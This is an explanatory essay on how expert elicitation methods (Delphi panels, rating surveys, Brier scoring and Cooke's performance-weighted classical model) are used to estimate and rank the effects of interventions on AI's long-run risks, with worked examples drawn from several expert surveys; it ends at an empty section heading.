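# Expert judgment on which interventions most affect the long-run future of AI

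## What it means to rank interventions by their long-run effect

Governments, AI companies and charitable funders spend money on measures meant to change how artificial intelligence turns out over decades. Nobody will be able to observe the results for a long time, so the people who choose among these measures collect judgments from AI researchers, policy specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. They do this by a fixed procedure, then turn the judgments into numbers and rank the options. In this field, an intervention is an action someone could take now that may change how AI turns out in the long run. The long-run trajectory is the course of civilisation over decades or longer, including whether it survives, who holds power and how good life is.

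This procedure is usually called expert elicitation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, uses the term for formal methods of collecting expert judgments and combining them into probabilities. Competing methods include anonymous panels that answer in rounds, panels that weight some members more than others, forecasting tournaments, and direct forecasts of a policy's effects. Each method requires a clear quantity for experts to estimate, but panels have often asked about a related quantity instead.

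### The number a funder needs

Suppose a foundation is choosing among three projects: third-party audits, in which outside inspectors test AI companies' models and safety practices; a campaign for an international treaty that limits the most dangerous kinds of AI development; and research on keeping AI systems under human control. The foundation cares only about whether AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity before 2100, and the chance of that is 5% if the foundation does nothing. The figures below are only illustrative.

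| Project | Cost | Chance of catastrophe with the grant | Effect (percentage points) | Effect per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | $20 million | 4.90% | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Treaty campaign | $5 million | 4.96% | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Safety research | $10 million | 4.94% | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The effect of an intervention is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome if someone makes the intervention) − P(outcome if nobody does)

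Everything that comes before the intervention stays the same in both cases. For a bad outcome, a negative effect is good news. Audits have the largest effect in the table, yet they come last once the foundation divides by cost, which it has to do if it is spreading a budget rather than picking one project at any price. (The division assumes that the tenth million buys as much as the first. For research and lobbying that is doubtful.)

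A treaty in force might cut the risk by one percentage point, from 5% to 4%, which is ten times what the audits achieve. But a foundation can only fund a campaign for a treaty. If the campaign raises the chance of a treaty by four percentage points, its expected effect is 0.04 × 1 point, or 0.04 points. Experts asked about "an international treaty" may well picture one that the major powers have signed and obey. A panel could then be right to rank treaties first, and the foundation right not to fund the campaign.

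### Which outcome to ask about

The ranking of interventions can depend on which outcome is used. Extinction is the simplest outcome to state. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, on threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. They also asked about "catastrophe", an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history meets that definition, since even the Black Death's deaths were spread over decades.

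Other panels use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years from late 2025. Their "catastrophic" level started at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the tournament's threshold is about 800 times higher in deaths, so the two studies' probabilities of catastrophe are not directly comparable.

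Some bad futures involve few deaths. The top level of Saeri and colleagues' severity scale also included "authoritarian lock-in", meaning oppressive rule that nobody can later undo. They concede that the items at this level may not be equally severe, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If a panel counts only deaths, an intervention against permanent dictatorship will score close to zero however well it works.

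Interventions can also affect how good the future is if humanity survives. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 20 percentage points of a future worth 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems, but there may be no known way to make progress on the larger one. Forethought considers this the strongest argument against prioritizing the quality of the future.

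### Trajectory change, and what lasts

To compare such different outcomes, a funder needs a common account of what it means to change the long run. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, pictures the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs that plot things that matter, such as wealth, happiness, technology and the state of science, over time. Some good deeds bring only fairly quick and predictable benefits, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. Others move the world along the same curves sooner. Edison's light bulb, for example, mostly brought forward something that another inventor would have produced. A trajectory change alters the curves themselves. The United States Constitution is an example, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to amend.

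Trajectory changes in Beckstead's sense include both preventing extinction, which is the extreme case, and modest changes, such as a lasting shift in values that makes the future a thousandth better. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes* uses the term only for lasting improvements other than the prevention of an existential catastrophe. Beckstead's wider sense is more useful to a funder, because both kinds of project compete for the same money.

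Beckstead also estimates how much is at stake, assuming that humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it gets that far, a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least 1% × 1% × 100 trillion, or 10 billion years, and an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years. This result depends on the two guesses of 1%. If each were 0.1%, the gain would be 100 years. The guesses don't change the ranking of interventions that all work by lowering the chance of extinction, because the length of the future multiplies all their effects equally. They do matter when comparing a project that guards against extinction with one that guards against, say, a bad but temporary government.

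MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break the value of a change into three factors:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how much better or worse the world is, per unit of time, in the state an intervention brings about. Persistence is how long that state lasts, and contingency is the share of that time when it would not have existed anyway. Suppose an audit law makes the world better by 3 units a year and stays in force for 40 years, but legislators would have passed the same law ten years later without the campaign for it. The campaign is responsible for only ten of the 40 years, so contingency is 0.25 and the campaign's effect is 3 × 40 × 0.25 = 30 units, whereas ignoring contingency would give 120.

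Accounting for contingency can lower even the estimated value of preventing extinction. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. On that view, cutting the risk of this kind of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of there being any civilisation by less than half a percentage point.

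AI affects these calculations mainly through persistence. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* summarize an argument that very capable AI could let institutions pursue fixed goals for millions of years, plausibly trillions. If persistence is set at a million years, it far outweighs the other two factors in the formula, although it is the factor experts have the least experience with. MacAskill and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to thinking and accept that other frameworks may suit some decisions better. A panel could use it to find out whether its members disagree about how much a treaty would help or about how long it would last.

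### Importance, risk, effect and rank

People often treat four tasks as one. Rating importance means placing a problem on a scale, as Saeri and colleagues did when they asked for severity ratings from 1 to 5. Estimating a risk means giving a probability. The same panel put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% on average, assuming governments and organisations add no further AI-specific safeguards. Estimating an intervention's effect means estimating the probability of an outcome with and without the intervention. Ranking interventions requires an estimate of each one's effect, usually its cost, and a rule for combining the answers of people who disagree.

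The size of a risk does not show how much good an intervention against it would do. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. But if a grant could either cut a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points or halve a 2% risk of equal severity, the second use would do ten times as much good. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasts in general have this limitation, since a 20% chance of some event gives a decision-maker little idea whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to say how the numbers would change under different policies.

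The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues provides some of the evidence needed for such a ranking. Its experts judged each risk with and without "pragmatic mitigations", and the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5 with the mitigations. But the experts judged the mitigations as a bundle, so a funder cannot tell what audits alone would contribute. The count is also a rough measure, because a risk that falls from 10.1% to 9.9% drops off the list. According to the study's notes, small changes to the severity scale could also move a risk across the threshold.

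### Who answers, and how to score them

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. In the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Superforecasters are chosen for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions whose answers become known within a year or so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified the group through research on these tournaments. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought domain experts gave the most valid answers but were scarce. Skilled forecasters might partly stand in for them, though some participants doubted this would work on highly technical and novel questions.

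Risk estimates depend heavily on who is asked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Numbers like these can at least be checked against what happens. On a panel that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported on, Tetlock complained that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 30% of the events they put at 30% occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

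The Brier score also penalises that kind of evasion. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The median superforecaster's 9% forecast of a catastrophe this century would score (0.09 − 1)², or 0.83, if one happens and 0.008 if not. The median expert's 20% forecast would score 0.64 or 0.04. The superforecaster therefore scores better if the century passes without a catastrophe, and the expert scores better otherwise. A single outcome is weak evidence of which of them judged the odds better, so forecasters average their scores over many questions.

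### Why the answers are so hard to check

Most of the forecasts that matter will be scored too late to guide the foundation's spending. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its participants' accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so a full comparison is decades away. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the more general worry that effects on the very long run may be so hard to predict that near-term considerations should mostly decide what we do, however much is at stake later.

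Waiting would not fully reveal an intervention's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the same Harvard Kennedy School panel, said that disaster managers succeed when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000, but the 100,000 is an estimate of something that did not happen. Disaster managers can at least compare many floods and fires, but there is only one civilisation. An experimenter would need about 740,000 worlds with the audits and as many without to tell a 4.90% risk from a 5.00% risk by the usual statistical standards. Even the direction of an effect can be in doubt. Beckstead calculates that speeding up development by a year might add 100 expected years of civilisation, by shortening the period in which nuclear war threatens, but allows that someone else might calculate a loss of 100.

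The probabilities are also often tiny. Beckstead grants that any single project will in all likelihood do very little to civilisation's long-term prospects, and bases his case on multiplying a small chance by an enormous value. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. An intervention that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower the probability of extinction by about one in 26,000. That is far less than the increment to which most people round their answers, so many will give the same figure for the risk with and without the intervention. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that "forecasting low probabilities is very little studied". The Brier score doesn't help much either. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01% differ tenfold, enough to reorder a funder's whole list, but if the event never happens their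 scores differ by only about one millionth.

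## The case for anonymous expert panels: the Delphi method and rating surveys

If nobody can check a panel's answers for decades, its organisers can still choose members carefully and manage how they influence one another. The Delphi method is a long-established procedure for this. Panellists answer the same questions in several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own.

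Supporters of the method argue that judging whether AI-assisted weapons are a worse threat than AI-assisted fraud takes some grasp of how each would come about, which a good general forecaster may lack. Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts over proven forecasters for this reason when they set up their panel on 24 kinds of AI risk. But experts who meet in person don't always pool what they know, because confident members dominate, juniors defer to seniors, and few people enjoy changing their minds in front of colleagues. Anonymity lets panellists weigh an argument without knowing whose it is, and change an earlier answer without embarrassment. Repeated rounds also help with disagreements about what words mean. Two experts may give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" only because one of them has a smaller disaster in mind, and reading each other's reasons gives them a chance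 to notice the difference.

### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version, which starts with an open round, without set questions, in which panellists say which issues matter. The organisers turn the replies into a questionnaire that asks for numbers. They then calculate the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and show these figures to the panellists, who answer again. Anyone outside the middle half may have to explain why, and the organisers pass on the explanation anonymously. Polling stops when the answers settle down, and the final average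 becomes the group's estimate. The version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) used four questionnaires. Most panels now skip the open first round.

Suppose seven panellists estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack causes a catastrophe by 2030, and answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 8% and the middle half runs from 2% to 20%, so the panellists at 1% and 60% have to give reasons. The one at 60% was counting any loss above $10 billion, while the questionnaire said $100 billion. That panellist rereads the definition and comes down to 12%. This removes a disagreement caused by a misread definition, and lowers the mean from about 15% to about 8% without changing the median.

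A panellist may lower an estimate only because six colleagues gave lower figures, and the numbers would look the same as if an argument had persuaded them. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that a wide spread of answers usually narrowed with each round, but narrowing alone doesn't show that anyone learned anything. In an experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's averages, others the group's reasons, and others no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the rest, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from every panellist, because people may give the same number for different reasons.

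### Whether it makes groups more accurate

RAND, which developed the Delphi method, got encouraging results in its early experiments. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, drew on about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions and found that face-to-face discussion tended to make groups less accurate. But RAND also published *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and argued that rigorous questionnaire methods should replace it except as an informal exercise. He based this partly on evidence that laypeople and experts often gave indistinguishable answers, which would undercut the main reason for assembling experts.

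Rowe and Wright give the best summary of the later comparisons. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Against a plain average of people who never interact, Delphi won in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The second comparison matters more for AI panels because averaging a one-off survey is much cheaper than running three rounds. But only five of the 12 wins were statistically significant increases in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may come from the same data. The other seven wins were partial, with Delphi doing better more often than not or only under some conditions. In one of the two losses, the Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items.

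It is also unclear what produces the gain. In some experiments, a comparison group answered again without feedback and did as well as the Delphi panellists or better, so the gain may come from thinking twice. Rowe and Wright reply that the feedback in such experiments was usually only an average, which left out the most useful part of the method. The subjects were also often students, and the questions were sometimes almanac facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter, about which students have little to contribute in any round. Expertise seemed to matter where researchers varied it. Staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them.

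That modestly supports using real experts who exchange real reasons, but it doesn't favour Delphi in particular. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that the method beats other structured procedures. In one of those procedures, panellists discuss their answers aloud before making a final private estimate; the later IDEA protocol is similar. In one partly favourable result, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would, which should worry anyone who wants probabilities of catastrophe. Experimenters could also look up the answers to almanac questions and football scores, but success on those is at best indirect evidence of a panel's skill at estimating how much a safeguard changes the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

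### 272 experts on 24 risks

The study by Saeri and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, comes much closer to the classical design than most of those experiments did. Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

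For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five severity levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who thought a risk would probably do moderate damage but might kill millions could put 60 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". A single rating would have hidden that smaller chance of catastrophe. In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms of everyone's answers, the full anonymous comments, and an AI-written summary of the comments.

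They did all this for two scenarios: "business as usual", with no further safeguards specific to AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". With mitigations, the number of risks with an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10% fell from 18 to five, but no risk fell below 5%. The five that stayed above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

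The order of the top risks means little because the estimates are so close. Under business as usual, dangerous capabilities came first at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%). The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. The risks also can't simply be added up, because many of them overlap or share causes. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the experts never estimated that figure, and the true chance could be far lower.

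The article's main text has no figure for how far answers moved between September and November, so it doesn't show how much the rounds contributed. This omission is unfortunate because movement is the only thing that separates a Delphi from an ordinary survey. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance to save time, which also made it easy to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the movement.

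In their written comments, panellists did find problems of definition. One expert, reading colleagues' remarks on AI that performs worse for some groups of people, asked whether "harm" was an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". The answer could easily change a rating. Some of these questions remained unsettled after three rounds. For the welfare of AI systems, experts disagreed about whether they were rating harm to the systems or to people, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts.

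Other disagreements remained because they were about the world. Experts roughly agreed on the typical level of harm but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities show the same kind of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that differing definitions explain part of it, but that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

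### The effect implied by two scenarios

The gap between the two scenarios is an estimate of what mitigation would achieve. The table compares them for five risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | about 40% |
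| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | about 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 60% |

The same experts answered for both scenarios, and severity fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks, so the panel clearly believed that mitigation helps. It is harder to say where it helps most. Saeri and colleagues point out that the largest falls came in risks that started high, and that this may only mean those risks had more room to fall. The last column offers a rough check. If mitigation removed the same share of every risk, the largest risks would lose the most percentage points even if they were no easier to reduce. Four of the five fit that pattern. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or states to build AI faster, loses a larger share, which might be a sign that the experts think races are easier to reduce. I would not rely on this difference, because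 each business-as-usual figure is uncertain by about five points either way.

A bigger difficulty is that "pragmatic mitigations" was loosely defined. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose, because a specific budget might have anchored the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different packages. One may have pictured better content filters and another a licensing law. If so, the gap between the scenarios is an average over different, unspecified packages.

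Even if a panel agreed on a package of interventions, their agreement would not show how its parts rank. Suppose audits and compulsory incident reporting would each cut a risk by 6 points on their own, but only by 8 together, because they catch many of the same failures. Audits would then cut the risk by 6 points in a country without incident reporting and by 2 in a country that already has it. A funder could not work out either figure from the panel's estimate of the combined 8 points alone.

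The organisers never asked the panel which mitigations would work, which is easy to forget once the results reach a wider audience. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, presents enforceable rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to. Those policies may be sensible, and some panellists did argue for regulation in their comments.

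### Surveys that rate the interventions themselves

Other researchers have asked experts about specific measures, usually in a single round. In an early example, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts for many safety practices, including audits and risk assessments before release. Because the experts supported so many practices so strongly, the results are not much use to someone who has to choose between them.

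In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take, and 76 completed the survey. On a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The table lists the eight measures that the survey identified as priorities. Agreement with each measure varied by risk, so the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed.

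| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Outside review of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59–79% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
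| Red lines that halt development | 51–78% |

The ranges overlap so much that the list is better read as a group of well-liked measures than as a ranking. Identity checks on customers, techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and safety cases (a developer's structured arguments that a system is safe) scored relatively low for effectiveness. Experts also had the most doubts about the feasibility of these measures, although no more than 9% called any single measure infeasible.

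Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best in combination. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits. Compared with the ratings of individual measures, access for outside researchers did worse and bans on high-stakes uses did better. Experts may have been allowing for overlap between measures, as in the example of audits and incident reports, but Uuk and colleagues warn that the survey was long and that the differences may just reflect inconsistent answers.

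The instructions asked experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. This separates a measure's effect from the chance that it is adopted and enforced well. But a funder can pay only for a chance of a law, as with the treaty campaign, and a regulator may then enforce that law badly. Several respondents objected to how much they were asked to assume.

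*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, came closer to a funder's question by asking 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research. Respondents rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that spending about $10 million on it over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

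Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came next at 20.22, then tests for deception and scheming at 20.19. Topics in classical machine learning theory, such as why very large networks don't overfit their data, clustered at the bottom. Security work often scored high on importance but low on tractability. Access control, for example, averaged 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* has a similar split. Shared tools and protocols are among its most cost-effective priorities, while its most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

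However, the average area had only about five ratings, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three on either question. The top-ranked area's perfect 5 for importance came from three respondents. A fourth answering "neutral" would have lowered its average to 4.5 and its rank from first to joint fourth. Respondents also rated only the areas they chose, so a gap between two areas may reflect different scoring habits between two sets of specialists. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

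The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, covered governance rather than technical work. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned it, and the organisers sent it to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term perspective. The survey defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. This is a sensible level for planning a strategy, but a funder must still estimate how far any given grant would advance the goal. The results are in a separate summary with conditions on sharing, which limits their use as public evidence.

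### Why a rating of 4 is not a change in probability

An agreement scale measures how strongly experts agree that an intervention is effective, not how large an effect they expect. Better data would therefore not turn a rating of "effective, 4 out of 5" into an estimate of the effect. An expert who is certain that audits would cut a 5% risk to 4.9% can strongly agree that audits are effective. Another who thinks a red line would probably do nothing, but might cut the risk to 2%, may only be neutral, even though the red line could easily have the larger expected effect.

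Counting the people who agree has the same problem. Imagine 90 of 100 experts think measure A works, and each of them expects it to lower a risk by 0.01 percentage points. Only 60 think measure B works, but each of them expects it to lower the risk by a full point. In each case, the other experts expect no effect. The panel's average estimate is 0.009 points for A and 0.6 for B, so the less popular measure has more than 60 times the expected effect.

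Arithmetic on the ratings adds another distortion, because the distances between answers are undefined. "Agree" may be much further from "neutral" than "strongly agree" is from "agree". In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, research on how language models reason shared 12th place among the 15 most promising areas. If the organisers had numbered the five answer options from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same responses would have put it 14th, behind research on evaluation methods.

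Organisers could define each point on the scale, so that 4 meant removing between a tenth and a quarter of a stated risk, but then they might as well ask for probabilities. Saeri and colleagues have shown that a large panel will give probabilities for two scenarios, and they propose a separate Delphi on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. An expert who judged all 24 risks under business as usual and then under each of the 27 measures would have to fill in 672 probability distributions, compared with 48 for the two scenarios. To keep the work manageable, the organisers would have to choose a handful of risks and measures before the first round.

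## The case for weighting experts and building explicit risk models

Most Delphi panels and rating surveys give every member's answer the same weight and ask about a whole risk at once. Supporters of more structured methods think this wastes information. Experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty, so organisers should test them on questions with known answers and give the most weight to those who do well. A question such as "How likely is a catastrophic AI-assisted cyberattack?" also combines many smaller ones, including how many attackers there are and how often defenders catch them, and people have real evidence about some of these. If a panel estimates the parts, a model can combine them, and the organisers can estimate an intervention's effect by changing one part instead of asking for new probabilities for each intervention.

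The evidence that experts need testing comes from fields other than AI. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own specialities, on subjects from invasive carp to ice sheets. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard calibration test, meaning that results as bad as theirs would occur less than 5% of the time if their stated probabilities were right.

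### How Cooke's classical model works

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way of testing and weighting experts, called the "classical model". Experts answer the questions the organisers care about and also seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or soon will. In one American study of food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

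For each question, an expert gives three numbers: the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Someone who answers 50, 180 and 600 to the beef question thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 50, an even chance that it is below 180, and a 5% chance that it is above 600. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*, and call the shares the organisers actually observe over *n* seed questions *s*. Then:

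relative entropy = sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p)

calibration score = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ 2n × relative entropy)

Relative entropy measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. For a well-calibrated expert, 2n times the relative entropy roughly follows a chi-square distribution, so the score is roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

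Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten seed questions.

| | True answers in each bin | Relative entropy | 2n × relative entropy | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Ben's ranges, which should have missed only one. Ana's ranges were perhaps slightly too wide, but with ten questions that could easily be luck. Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because that would require splitting the answers into groups of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The best possible result, 1, 4, 4, 1, scores about 0.83.

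A calibration score says little about how useful an expert's ranges are, so the model adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extend it by 10%. They then calculate how far the expert's distribution departs from one spread evenly over the interval:

information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p / r)

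Here *r* is the share of the interval that each bin covers. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the organisers use a logarithmic scale.) If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 10, 30 and 50 gets an information score of 0.58, and one who answers 20, 30 and 40 gets 1.16.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If Ana's information score averages 0.58 and Ben's averages 1.16, their products are 0.32 and 0.002, so Ana gets more than 99% of the weight even though Ben's ranges are half as wide. In practice Ben would probably get no weight, because the model excludes experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the panel the highest combined score. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

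By design, these weights depend mostly on calibration. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Information scores differ far less, so narrow ranges help an expert only if they usually contain the truth. With the cutoff in place, an expert who wants a high score over many questions does best by reporting honest beliefs.

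### Whether the weights work on new questions

In Colson and Cooke's review, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the same seed questions used to set them. Weights are bound to do well on those questions, so a harder test holds some of them back. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and leave two for checking the forecasts. When Colson and Cooke averaged over all such splits, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.1% if weighting made no difference. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

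The performance-weighted panels won these comparisons on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On hidden questions, their calibration scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The performance-weighted panels won because their ranges were much narrower. A funder who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably stay with equal weights.

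Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting them. The true answer to the beef question was 200. The 48 experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the simple average of experts' medians had typical errors 1.46 times as large as the median of an equally weighted combination, and 1.65 times as large as the median of a performance-weighted combination. Typical errors were therefore only about 13% larger with equal weighting than with performance weighting, and this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

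Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, and other researchers' tests were less clearly favourable. By Colson and Cooke's account, the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers hid one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is unfair to weighting. They imagine two experts predicting coin flips, one of whom gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so the panel's forecast is 50%. If the tester hides one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel gives the hidden tail only a 32% chance. A hidden head would also get only 32%.

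This seems a good reply. The bias should also put weighting at a slight disadvantage in the tests with more hidden questions, and weighting still performed better in them. Eggstaff and colleagues separately tried almost every possible split in 62 mostly older studies and also found a significant advantage for weighting.

Experts' scores also reflect real differences between them, not just luck or a good day, at least on questions like the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts didn't differ, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. Instead, the real panel's average calibration was better than that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three.

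The weights in any single study can still be very unstable. One of the 49 studies asked 20 experts about ice sheets and used 16 seed questions. When the reviewers recalculated the weights using every possible group of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one group. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, so dropping three questions could make the forecast depend entirely on a different expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

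### Forecasts to the year 2300

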